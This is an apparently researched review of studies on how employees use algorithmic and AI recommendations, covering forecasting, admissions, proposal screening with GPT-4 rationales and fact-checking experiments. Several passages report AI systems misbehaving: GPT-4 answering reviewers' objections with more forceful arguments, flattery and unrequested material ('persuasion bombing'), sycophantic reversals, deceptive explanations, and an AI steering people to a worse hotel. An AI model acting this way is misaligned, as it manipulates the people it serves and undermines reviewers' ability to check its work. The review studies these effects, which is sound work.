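In some workplaces, the recommendation itself may have little influence. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and left the decision to them.

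The researchers built two models that used the same kinds of information and were about equally accurate, but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each application, officers saw the score from one model, picked at random, so the researchers could test the effect of a higher score without deliberately giving anyone a worse assessment.

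Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%. That difference could easily be due to chance. If officers were giving the score much weight, the effect should also have grown steadily with the gap between the two scores, but it did not.

The random choice between scores showed that the displayed score had little effect on officers' decisions. The university's records alone would have suggested that officers were following it, because admission rates rose steadily with the score. But the models had learned from earlier admissions decisions, so they tended to favour the same applicants that officers would have favoured anyway.

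The effect may not be small, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. With a starting probability of 4%, a rise of 1.1 points would mean that drawing the more favorable model raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. For most applicants whose two scores differed, the scores were also only one or two steps apart, so the experiment provides less evidence about how officers would react to a drastically different assessment.

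Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether officers ignored the scores or considered them and sensibly discounted small differences. Officers could read recommendation letters that the models never received, and they worked within a structured process that held them accountable. Since there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit, the experiment also cannot show whether decisions would have improved if the scores had influenced them more. It does suggest that an explanation may change little where employees already treat the output as a minor consideration. Some organisations want employees to treat it that way. For example, Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* describes a global health competition that used AI to filter out weak proposals so that human evaluators could concentrate on promising ones.

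### Why overrides hurt at Tapestry and helped in lending

The Tapestry and lending results do not directly contradict each other, because lower acceptance and better overrides are different outcomes. If the allocators had rejected more recommendations, but mostly bad ones, readability would have lowered acceptance and still raised sales. Instead, the allocators' overrides did harm while the loan evaluators' overrides helped, and that difference needs explaining.

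One likely reason is that the loan rationales helped evaluators pick out particular cases to doubt. The reasons varied between applicants and sometimes conflicted. The explanation for a moving average is the same for every store, recent sales, so it doesn't show which forecasts are less reliable. An allocator with her own theory of demand can use that theory to object to any forecast that surprises her. This resembles the kind of disagreement that did not help in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the person and the algorithm simply judged the case differently.

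The evaluators could also check more of what they doubted. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, explanations helped only those who had extensive information to compare them with. An allocator can confirm last week's sales, but when she blames them on the rain, she usually cannot quickly check whether she is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues found, using mazes, that an explanation is most useful when it makes a wrong answer easy to recognise.

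This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Tapestry compared two models, while the lending experiments compared decisions with and without an explanation. A better test would use one model throughout. The firm would randomly choose which allocators could see how the model worked and, separately, which learned that colleagues had helped build it. The firm would also record what each allocator would have ordered without the advice.

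If acceptance fell only among allocators who had not heard about their colleagues' role, peer involvement would explain the Tapestry result better than opacity. If it fell among everyone who could see the method, the firm would still need to check whether the extra overrides were mainly of bad forecasts. It could then add a warning to forecasts whose inputs conflict, such as a week of unusually low sales just before a holiday, and see whether allocators started overriding those forecasts and accepting the others.

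## What does an employee need to know in order to depart from a recommendation well?

An employee who overrides a system well usually has private information, meaning knowledge that helps predict the outcome but that the system does not use, and knows that the system does not use it. For example, a shop manager may know that a street festival will pass her door next week, while the sales forecast takes no account of festivals. Firms often leave the final decision to employees because they may have such information. But if the manager can't tell whether the forecast already allows for the festival, she doesn't know how much to add to it.

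### A festival that the algorithm ignores

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, model this situation. The outcome depends on public features, such as past sales and price, and on private features, which the employee knows about but the algorithm does not use. In the simplest version, the effects add up:

sales = effect of public features + effect of private features + chance

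If the algorithm estimates the effect of the public features well, the best forecast is its figure plus the effect of the employee's private information. In most weeks, the private information has no effect.

Balakrishnan and colleagues expected people to use naive advice weighting instead, giving the algorithm's forecast the same weight every time:

final forecast = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

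Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 sales for both a festival week and an ordinary week, but the festival will add 40. The manager makes her own estimate for each week and averages it with the algorithm's forecast, so w is 0.5.

| | Festival week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own estimate | 120 | 80 |
| Average of the two | 110 | 90 |
| Best forecast | 140 | 100 |

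She ends up 30 short in the festival week because she follows the algorithm too closely, and 10 short in the ordinary week, when she has nothing to add, because she follows it too little. Her estimates make sense if she always puts ordinary trade at 80, which is 20 too low, and correctly adds 40 for the festival. Averaging then leaves half of her error about ordinary trade in place and removes half of her correct adjustment for the festival.

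No other value of w solves the problem, because the best forecast for the festival week is higher than both figures and no average of them can equal it. Her weight on advice should be 1 in the ordinary week and −1 in the festival week, when she should move away from the algorithm's forecast.

Leaving chance aside, averaging would produce errors totalling 4 × 30 + 48 × 10 = 600 sales over a year with four festival weeks. Accepting every forecast would produce errors totalling 4 × 40 = 160. A firm that compared these totals might conclude that the manager should stop adjusting the forecasts, even though she knows about the festivals, the one thing the algorithm misses.

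She avoids both errors once she learns that the algorithm ignores festivals. In each week she starts from the forecast of 100, adds 40 for the festival and makes no other change. Without that knowledge, she can't tell whether 100 means ordinary trade of 100, or weak trade of 60 plus 40 for the festival. She should add 40 in the first case and nothing in the second, so it is understandable that she settles on a figure in between.

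Averaging can also mislead an employee when her estimate and the algorithm's rest on the same evidence. If both point to a busy week because last month was busy, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for failing to allow for this overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of how people combine private information with an AI's recommendation.

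### Telling people what the algorithm uses

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their prediction in an online experiment where people forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's forecasts. Participants did tend towards a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told users which inputs the algorithm uses but not how it combines them. This feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers steered users away from averaging altogether, so that users relied only on their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. That reduced error by 34%.

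Feature transparency is much easier for a firm to provide than most of the explanations in earlier experiments. A firm can use it even when nobody can trace the model's calculations, and a vendor that wants to keep its method secret might still agree to list the inputs. Employees also don't see a formula they could second-guess, the way Tapestry's allocators second-guessed the moving average.

Knowing what data the algorithm learned from would probably help the shop manager less. If she reads that it learned from five years of sales in 400 shops, she has a reason to trust all its forecasts, but she can't tell from this that the festival week's forecast is the one to change.

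However, a list of inputs has to stay up to date. If the firm adds a festival calendar to the system, the system's forecast for the festival week will rise to 140. A manager who still believes the forecast leaves out festivals will add another 40 and order for 180.

### What a short list leaves open

Many systems show only the few factors that mattered most in a case, so the reader has to work out what a factor's omission means. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) analyse software that picks out a few facts about each case for a person to consider. They distinguish naive readers, who consider only the facts shown, from sophisticated readers, who also consider why the software chose those facts.

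Suppose 30% of applicants for a delivery job have no driving licence, and the software always highlights a missing licence. When the screen does not mention the licence, a sophisticated recruiter concludes that the applicant has one. A naive recruiter still thinks there is a 30% chance that the licence is missing, and may waste time checking or pass over a suitable person.

Guo and Spiess prove that a method of choosing facts that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers, which is also far easier to compute. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than price, because extra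 facts can mislead a naive reader more than they help. These readers are mathematical models, so the work doesn't show whether most employees are more like the naive or the sophisticated ones.

The shop manager would have a similar problem with a chart of the three largest influences on her forecast. If the festival is not among them, the algorithm may not use festivals as an input, or it may have included this one with little effect on the forecast. A feature attribution that shows only the largest influences therefore can't replace a complete list of inputs.

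### Cases unlike those the system learned from

Sometimes a system has all the relevant facts about a case but was built on data from too few similar cases. An ice-cream seller's forecasting model may take temperature into account, but if its data include no day above 32°C, its forecast for a day at 39°C is an extrapolation. The seller has no information about the temperature that the model lacks, but it would help her to know that the day is hotter than any in the model's data.

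People should adjust an AI's predictions more for outliers, cases unlike those in its training data, than for ordinary cases. In the experiments described in *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants who faced both made adjustments that were too similar. Their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who faced only ordinary cases or only outliers. People could apparently find a suitable adjustment for one kind of case, but struggled to switch between two.

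The researchers then added a warning when a case had unusual values and an endorsement when its values were typical. On average, the warning alone brought people's predictions 35% closer to the best possible ones, the endorsement alone 28% closer, and both together 49% closer. The endorsement matters because people also lose accuracy by changing forecasts they should leave alone. In a further experiment, the messages still helped when values fell only slightly outside the range of the training data.

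### What car-parts merchants knew

Field experiments in car-parts retailing show how much the value of employees' adjustments can depend on the product. In the first, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that overrides of a data-driven tool by merchants, who decide what shops stock, reduced profitability by 5.77%.

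George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the tool flagged poorly selling parts for removal from shops, and that merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in randomly chosen shops and ignored them in the others. Overrides increased profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market, but the tool did better alone for older parts, which made up the majority.

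New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but merchants could also learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts are in demand before independent retailers sell many of them. Merchants told the researchers that they often discussed this kind of information with suppliers.

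Merchants did better in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where their adjustments raised profits by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*). The merchants changed the demand forecast that fed into an inventory algorithm, and the algorithm still worked out how much to stock.

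The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Adjustments reduced the average squared forecast error by about 61% for new products but made almost no difference to it for established products, which made up 97% of the range. The tenth of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gain in profit, and the top fifth accounted for nearly all of it. Adjustments reduced profits for some groups of lower-earning products.

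Merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of high-margin established products and 79% of low-margin ones, but the changes increased profitability only for the high-margin products. This pattern resembles the uniform habit that Balakrishnan and colleagues found online. It could also mean that merchants took less care over parts that brought in little money.

Good information does not guarantee a better forecast, because an adjustment can be too large. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is 10 too low for one part and 10 too high for another. A merchant has heard something about both, and raises the first by 30 and lowers the second by 30. She has moved both forecasts in the right direction, but each is now wrong by 20. Kesavan and colleagues express the general rule in terms of variance, a measure of how widely errors are spread:

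variance of final errors = variance of algorithm's errors + variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance is negative when adjustments tend to offset the algorithm's errors. In the example, the variance after adjustment is 100 + 900 − 2 × 300 = 400, four times the original. Setting aside any constant bias, adjustments help only when this offsetting removes more variance than the adjustments add. At the retailer, adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but removed 2 × 2,065 = 4,130, so they made forecasts more accurate.

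Adjustments were especially profitable for parts from large suppliers, even though they did not measurably improve the accuracy of those forecasts. This may be partly because some errors cost more than others. According to George Mason University, drivers who need a part will go elsewhere rather than wait, so a merchant may lose more by ordering too few of a high-margin part than by ordering too many. An employee who departs from a forecast therefore needs to know what each kind of error costs and whether the system has already allowed for it.

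Merchants helped with new products in both experiments, but helped overall in only one. How they intervened may explain part of the difference. In the earlier experiment, a merchant's veto overrode the tool's decision to remove a product. In the later one, merchants contributed what they knew about demand and left the stocking calculation to the software. Similarly, the shop manager should add 40 to the algorithm's forecast instead of making a new one. But the experiments differed in other ways, and nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

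*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker (2025) that takes this division of labour further. Managers supply a forecast, and the method corrects it for their biases and converts it into a range of likely demand. The shop manager's estimates are always 20 too low, so this correction would turn her 120 into 140 and her 80 into 100. Across eight experiments, including some where the private information was images or sounds, the method did better than both managers' own orders and algorithmic benchmarks.

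### Knowing how good one's own information is

An employee can know exactly what a system leaves out and still rely too heavily on her own information. The manager's belief that a festival adds 40 sales may rest on a single year when the weather was unusually good. Judges who set bail may also learn things about a defendant that an algorithm does not use. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

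In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied why people underuse AI predictions. Participants in their online experiment judged whether statements were true or false, and some saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had simply followed it.

People might underuse an AI because they doubt it, or because they are too sure of themselves. To tell which, the researchers estimated how much weight participants gave the AI's estimate and their own information in their final judgements, and compared both with the ideal weights. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, and almost all of the problem came from overconfidence in their own information.

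For example, suppose an AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being false, which is odds of 4 to 1. A participant has a hunch that it is true and feels 80% sure, so she thinks the two judgements cancel out and the statement is equally likely to be true or false. But if her hunches are right only 60% of the time, the odds in favour of her hunch are just 1.5 to 1. If the two judgements are independent and true and false statements are equally common, the combined odds that the statement is false are 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1. That is a probability of 73%, so she should follow the AI.

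This participant needs to learn how often her own hunches are right. Telling her more about how the AI works would not correct her mistake, because she already gives it the credit it deserves. This fits the experiment by Dargnies and colleagues, in which managers delegated more hiring decisions to an algorithm after learning how many of their own choices had been right, but not after seeing its formula.

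Overconfidence may not be the main obstacle everywhere. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied radiologists. According to the fact-checking paper, this earlier study attributed the underuse of AI to too little confidence in the AI. The radiologists did no better on average when given AI predictions, but they improved when given contextual information that the AI lacked.

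In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

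That estimate applies to factual statements that participants presumably had no inside knowledge of. An employee, by contrast, may have private information that the model lacks. Even a model that predicts perfectly from past sales will forecast 100 for the festival week unless somebody gives it the festival's date.

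## Do reasons written by a language model change the picture?

Written reasons can make a recommendation more persuasive, but in the main field experiment they did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. Language models do make it easier for employees to add information that the system lacks. A shop manager, for example, can type in the date of a street festival and get a new forecast, with reasons in plain English. But those reasons may not describe how the model arrived at the forecast.

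### Where the reasons come from

When a language model only puts another model's feature attributions into sentences, a reviewer can compare the sentences with the attributions, as Pratama and Tseng did. If a lender instead has the language model read the file and make the recommendation itself, there may be no attributions to compare its reasons with.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to screen proposals for a competition. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote step-by-step reasoning, then a short explanation, and then a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. Because a language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, the reasoning influenced the percentage. But Lane and colleagues caution that this reasoning was not a record of the actual decision process. The same proposal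 could also get different reasons and a different percentage on another run.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates an explanation's fidelity, which it calls faithfulness, from its plausibility (whether it seems coherent to a reader) and its utility (whether it helps the reader do something). A plausible explanation with low fidelity can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

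One way to test fidelity is to change a single fact and see how the recommendation and the reasons change. Suppose a language model recommends declining an application because the applicant has been in her job for only fourteen months. The lender runs the file 20 times and gets 16 refusals. It then changes only her postcode, runs the file another 20 times and gets 6 refusals. If the reasons given for refusing always mention her time in the job and never her postcode, they were at most a partial explanation. Repeating the test on many files would show how often the reasons omit a fact that affected the result, but only among the facts the lender chose to change.

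Published fidelity scores need similar care. The thesis treats the reliability of existing measures for step-by-step reasoning as a research question. Also, one model's score on exam questions is weak evidence about a different model that reads loan files.

Checking whether a reason is true is easier than checking whether it is why the system made the recommendation. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote explanations for products such as instant coffee and hotel rooms while participants were taking part. The researchers had another language model check whether each claim about sustainability matched a verified attribute of the product, and relabelled some of the explanations by hand. This kind of check can catch an invented fact, but not an explanation that correctly calls a coffee organic when the shop's system recommended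 it for its profit margin.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 with MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. They picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a competition on health equity. Evaluators used five criteria to decide whether each proposal should pass the first screening. MIT Solve's screeners considered three of these objective: whether the proposal had at least a prototype, addressed the competition's question and relied on technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

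GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately, using examples of past decisions. A proposal had to score at least 75% on every criterion to pass. The system recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28.

The 228 evaluators were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students and recent graduates. Each worked in two of three conditions: without the AI's recommendations, with the recommendations alone, or with the recommendations and a rationale for each criterion. A timer allowed them two and a half minutes per proposal, and together they made 3,002 decisions.

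| How often evaluators' decisions matched the AI's | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Proposals the AI would reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Proposals the AI would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

The first column shows how often people agreed with the AI without knowing what it had recommended. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding the rationale raised it by only two more. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators accepted 67% of recommendations, but that average includes decisions by people who never saw a recommendation.

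The rationales had the most effect when the AI's grounds were hard to check. When the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, such as whether it deserved a reviewer's time, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. When the grounds were objective, such as whether the application included a prototype, the rationale made no significant difference. These effects were similar among experts and non-experts.

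Evaluators who clicked around the screen more often were more likely to override the AI's rejections on objective criteria, especially if they had its rationales. Closer reading may have exposed the AI's mistakes. But Lane and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may have been looking for information to justify their decision.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, found that evaluators agreed with the model more when a rationale was persuasive and when the rationales for different criteria were consistent with one another. This consistency is weak confirmation because the rationales all came from one model, like the agreeing verdicts in the used-car experiment.

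### More rejections, but not better ones

In the 2025 version, evaluators made better decisions with AI than without it, whether or not they saw rationales. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), the 2026 revision found that recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no AI, but recommendations with rationales did not. Adding rationales to recommendations did not improve decisions in either version.

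According to Okoone, the study measured evaluators' decisions against the judgement of a panel of four experts. By that standard, the rationales led evaluators to let through fewer weak proposals but reject substantially more good ones. The researchers conclude that persuasive text replaced independent checking, so evaluators overrode the AI less often when it was wrong.

More rejections would not necessarily make decisions worse. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 60 proposals, 20 of which experts would have kept, and its rationales persuade evaluators to reject six more of the 60 than they otherwise would. If the rationales are equally persuasive for good and weak proposals, about four of the extra rejections will be right and two wrong, a small gain. If three are right and three are wrong, evaluators make no more correct decisions than before, and three more good proposals are rejected.

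At MIT Solve, that loss could matter more than it appears to from the count. Outside judges see every proposal that passes the first screening, so they can still turn down a weak one, but they never see a good one that the evaluators rejected. In normal use, two people screen each proposal independently and discuss it if they disagree. If both read the same persuasive rationale, they may make the same mistake and so never discuss the proposal. Okoone notes that the researchers think rationales could be more useful in work such as fraud detection, where a firm may want its staff to be cautious.

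The number of wrong rejections also depended on how strict the system was. Lane and colleagues chose the 75% threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, so that the AI would reject more than half the proposals. Evaluators without recommendations agreed with only 38% of the AI's rejections. A lower threshold would have produced fewer disputed rejections, and so fewer rationales supporting them.

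The experiment has other limits. Wright describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, although more than two-thirds were students or recent graduates. They had little time for checking in two and a half minutes. An expert panel's opinion cannot show which proposals would have succeeded. Even the evaluators without recommendations could open an AI-written summary of each proposal. The experiment used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Newer models should make fewer mistakes but may write more convincing defences of them.

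### Asking the model to defend itself

An employee who doubts a written reason can question it, which a bar chart doesn't allow. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied consultants who tried this. According to Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to work on a business problem, and when they tried to validate its output, it generated more forceful arguments for its answer.

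State of AI reports that when the consultants, who worked for Boston Consulting Group, checked facts, objected or pointed out an inconsistency, GPT-4 restated its original conclusion more forcefully. It also added flattery, authoritative-sounding comparisons and dashboards that nobody had requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". It is a problem for firms that rely on a person to review the output, because the reviewer's questions produce more material supporting the answer she is trying to check.

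Language models can also be sycophantic, or overly agreeable, which Lane and colleagues list among the risks of written rationales. A sycophantic model might change a correct recommendation just because an employee objected to it, so the employee can't infer much from whether the model keeps its recommendation.

For example, a loan officer might ask whether the model took into account the permanent contract that the applicant signed last week. The model might reply that it did, but that a missed payment matters more. It writes this reply after making the recommendation, so the officer can't assume that the reply records how the model reached it. She would learn more by resubmitting the application with the contract clearly included and seeing whether the recommendation changes, repeating the test if the results vary.

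An employee also can't tell whether an explanation is true from how convincing it sounds. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed AI-generated explanations to 589 people in an experiment on misinformation. The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. A workplace system may have no instruction to deceive anyone, but the result shows that a false explanation can be at least as convincing as a true one.

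### Reading the evidence instead

If the model's own account isn't enough to judge its recommendation, employees need to check the evidence it describes. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims to assess. An AI had labelled each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Participants could use its prediction or say that the claim needed more research. They could also open two documents the AI had based its answer on. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

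One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. A third of the participants saw only this verdict, restated in a sentence. Another third saw reasons for the verdict, for example that the claim distorted a quotation and that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy within three years. The rest saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, in the form of phrases from the documents that had raised or lowered it.

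The researchers produced these last explanations with a method that first identifies which passages influence the model's certainty and then has the model describe them. This ties the text more closely to the model's behaviour but can make it harder to read. Some participants had difficulty understanding explanations like one for the windmill claim, which noted that the words "expended to" in a document matched "invested in building" in the claim.

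| | Verdict restated | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right prediction | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used a wrong prediction | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so neither kind of explanation measurably changed how much people relied on the AI. In all three groups, people were about twice as likely to use a correct prediction as an incorrect one. Warren and colleagues credit the documents for this, which is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had access to them, so there was no group without documents to compare.

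The last row shows a clearer effect. People who received written reasons were less likely to open all the documents. This did them no measurable harm here, perhaps because most still opened at least one document for each claim. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar effect with eye tracking. Participants welcomed the explanations, but the explanations drew their attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. The explanations did not significantly change how many recommendations participants accepted or how confident they were.

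In the fact-checking experiment, people who used the AI's explanations more often tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the documents more often tended to trust it less (−0.29). Each relationship accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in trust. Distrust may have led people to the documents, as one participant reported: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The documents may also have lowered people's trust by exposing the AI's mistakes. Lower trust was reasonable, since the AI was wrong half the time.

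The earlier figure of 18% for the link between trust scores and behaviour comes from this same experiment, which the doctoral thesis includes. That figure is uncertain. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but Warren and colleagues report the opposite within each of the three groups. The groups did not differ measurably in trust or reliance, so the two results are hard to reconcile, and one of them may be an error.

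The experiment also shows how much the task affects what people read. In early trials, people had unlimited time to judge whether each claim was true, and they concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction and limited people to five minutes per claim. The situation of an employee with sixty files to clear is closer to the revised task, and the employee may have far less than five minutes for each file.

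### Sources, doubts and warnings

Listing sources can reduce over-reliance on a written answer. Warren and colleagues review a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which people relied less on wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers when the language model listed its sources. The researchers had made sure the sources were accurate, but participants clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the names of the sources had more effect than their contents. If so, a reputable name beside a wrong answer could mislead people.

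Warren and colleagues had removed the names from their documents, but some participants still looked for signs of authority, judging a document by whether it contained statistics. An employee might make the same mistake with a rationale that is full of figures.

Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to make people more likely to check it. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, a far larger share than usually follows links to outside pages. A lender could place the payment record beside the sentence that mentions a missed payment, which would also make the reason easier to check.

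Warren and colleagues write in their review that visible inconsistencies can also help. One of their own participants wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that contradictions in an algorithm's reasons helped loan evaluators override it when they should. But a language model that turns conflicting attributions into a smooth paragraph may hide the contradiction that would have made an evaluator look again.

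Stating uncertainty reduces reliance, but this helps only if the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. In earlier work that Warren and colleagues review, adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." to a language model's answers lowered over-reliance. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 63% of the predictions made with high certainty and 47% of those made with low certainty. This was a sensible response, but it could not help them pick out correct predictions, because the researchers had deliberately balanced the claims so that the AI was no more accurate when it was more certain. The percentages that GPT-4 gave at MIT Solve may be similarly unhelpful, since Lane and colleagues say they were not true probabilities.

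An explanation can also leave some of the reasoning to the reader. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested partial explanations on two tasks, finding the shortest path through a network and correcting errors in a text. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, but the results depended on the task's difficulty and how much people enjoy effortful thinking. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers suggest testing reasons both for and against a proposal, although a similar design did not improve people's accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' study.

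*AI Watchdog* tested warnings shown during a conversation in which an AI steers people towards a particular choice. Participants followed the AI's recommendation 72% of the time without warnings and 54% of the time with a simple warning at the relevant moment. In one task, half of those without warnings chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated, compared with 13% of those who received the simple warning. Warnings that also forced people to stop and think did not significantly reduce compliance. None of the warnings made people better at flagging the manipulation, so people may have become more cautious without learning to recognise it.

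All of these measures depend on people wanting to see the explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments in which Alex Chan had people act as loan officers. About 80% chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them.

In another of Chan's experiments, an AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now had good reason to doubt the label if it was based on the gap. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through how the two pieces of information fitted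 together, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

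## Can employees be taught to read recommendations well?

In experiments, training has helped some people use recommendations better, but inconsistently, and people who feel knowledgeable about AI can still misread a recommendation. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. On average, managers rated the dashboard higher when it included explanations, but most groups understood it no better, and some understood it worse.

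The researchers recreated the dashboard shown in a vendor's advertising. In the original, the top-ranked applicant had a much lower skill match than those below, and nothing on the screen explained the ranking. Each manager first judged a version without explanations, then one of three versions with explanations, assigned at random. One named the features that mattered for each applicant, such as expected salary. Another gave counterfactuals, such as that the third applicant would have come first with five more years of experience. The last listed the model's general criteria, including more than five years' experience and an expected salary below €50,000.

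Kalff and Simbeck asked managers how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful the dashboard was, and whether they felt able to act on it. They combined the answers into one score, so the results don't show how trust alone changed. To measure understanding, they counted right answers to five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills." Managers could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so a manager who guessed would get 1.67 right on average.

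All three explanations raised the combined rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The increase was 0.3 to 0.5 points among managers with medium or high AI literacy. Among those with low literacy, it could be due to chance. The table shows the average number of right answers before and after managers saw an explanation. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
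|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Managers with medium literacy rated the dashboard about 0.5 points higher when it listed the general criteria, but they gave about 0.5 fewer correct answers on average. A vendor that only asked them for feedback would have thought this version was a success.

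The explanation showing important features was the only one that clearly helped anyone, and it helped only managers with high literacy. That result is uncertain because the high-literacy group that saw it started unusually low on the plain dashboard, where the other two high-literacy groups averaged 2.29 and 2.48. If this group had started at 2.4, it would have gained about one answer instead of 1.4. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and warn that the group may have been unusual.

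The experiment also had no group that judged the plain dashboard twice, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second score. It made nine comparisons, so one or two of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The evidence that the general criteria confused people is stronger because scores fell at all three levels of literacy.

### Rating oneself and taking a test

The managers had rated their own AI literacy using 15 of the 30 statements in a questionnaire called SNAIL, the "scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy". Each statement describes something a person might be able to do, such as "explain how machine learning works at a general level". Kalff and Simbeck used five statements each on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application.

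On the plain dashboard, managers who rated themselves highest averaged between 1.98 and 2.48 right answers, while those who rated themselves lowest averaged between 2.70 and 2.93. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. People need some knowledge of a subject to notice what they don't know about it, so a beginner may rate herself higher than someone who has studied it.

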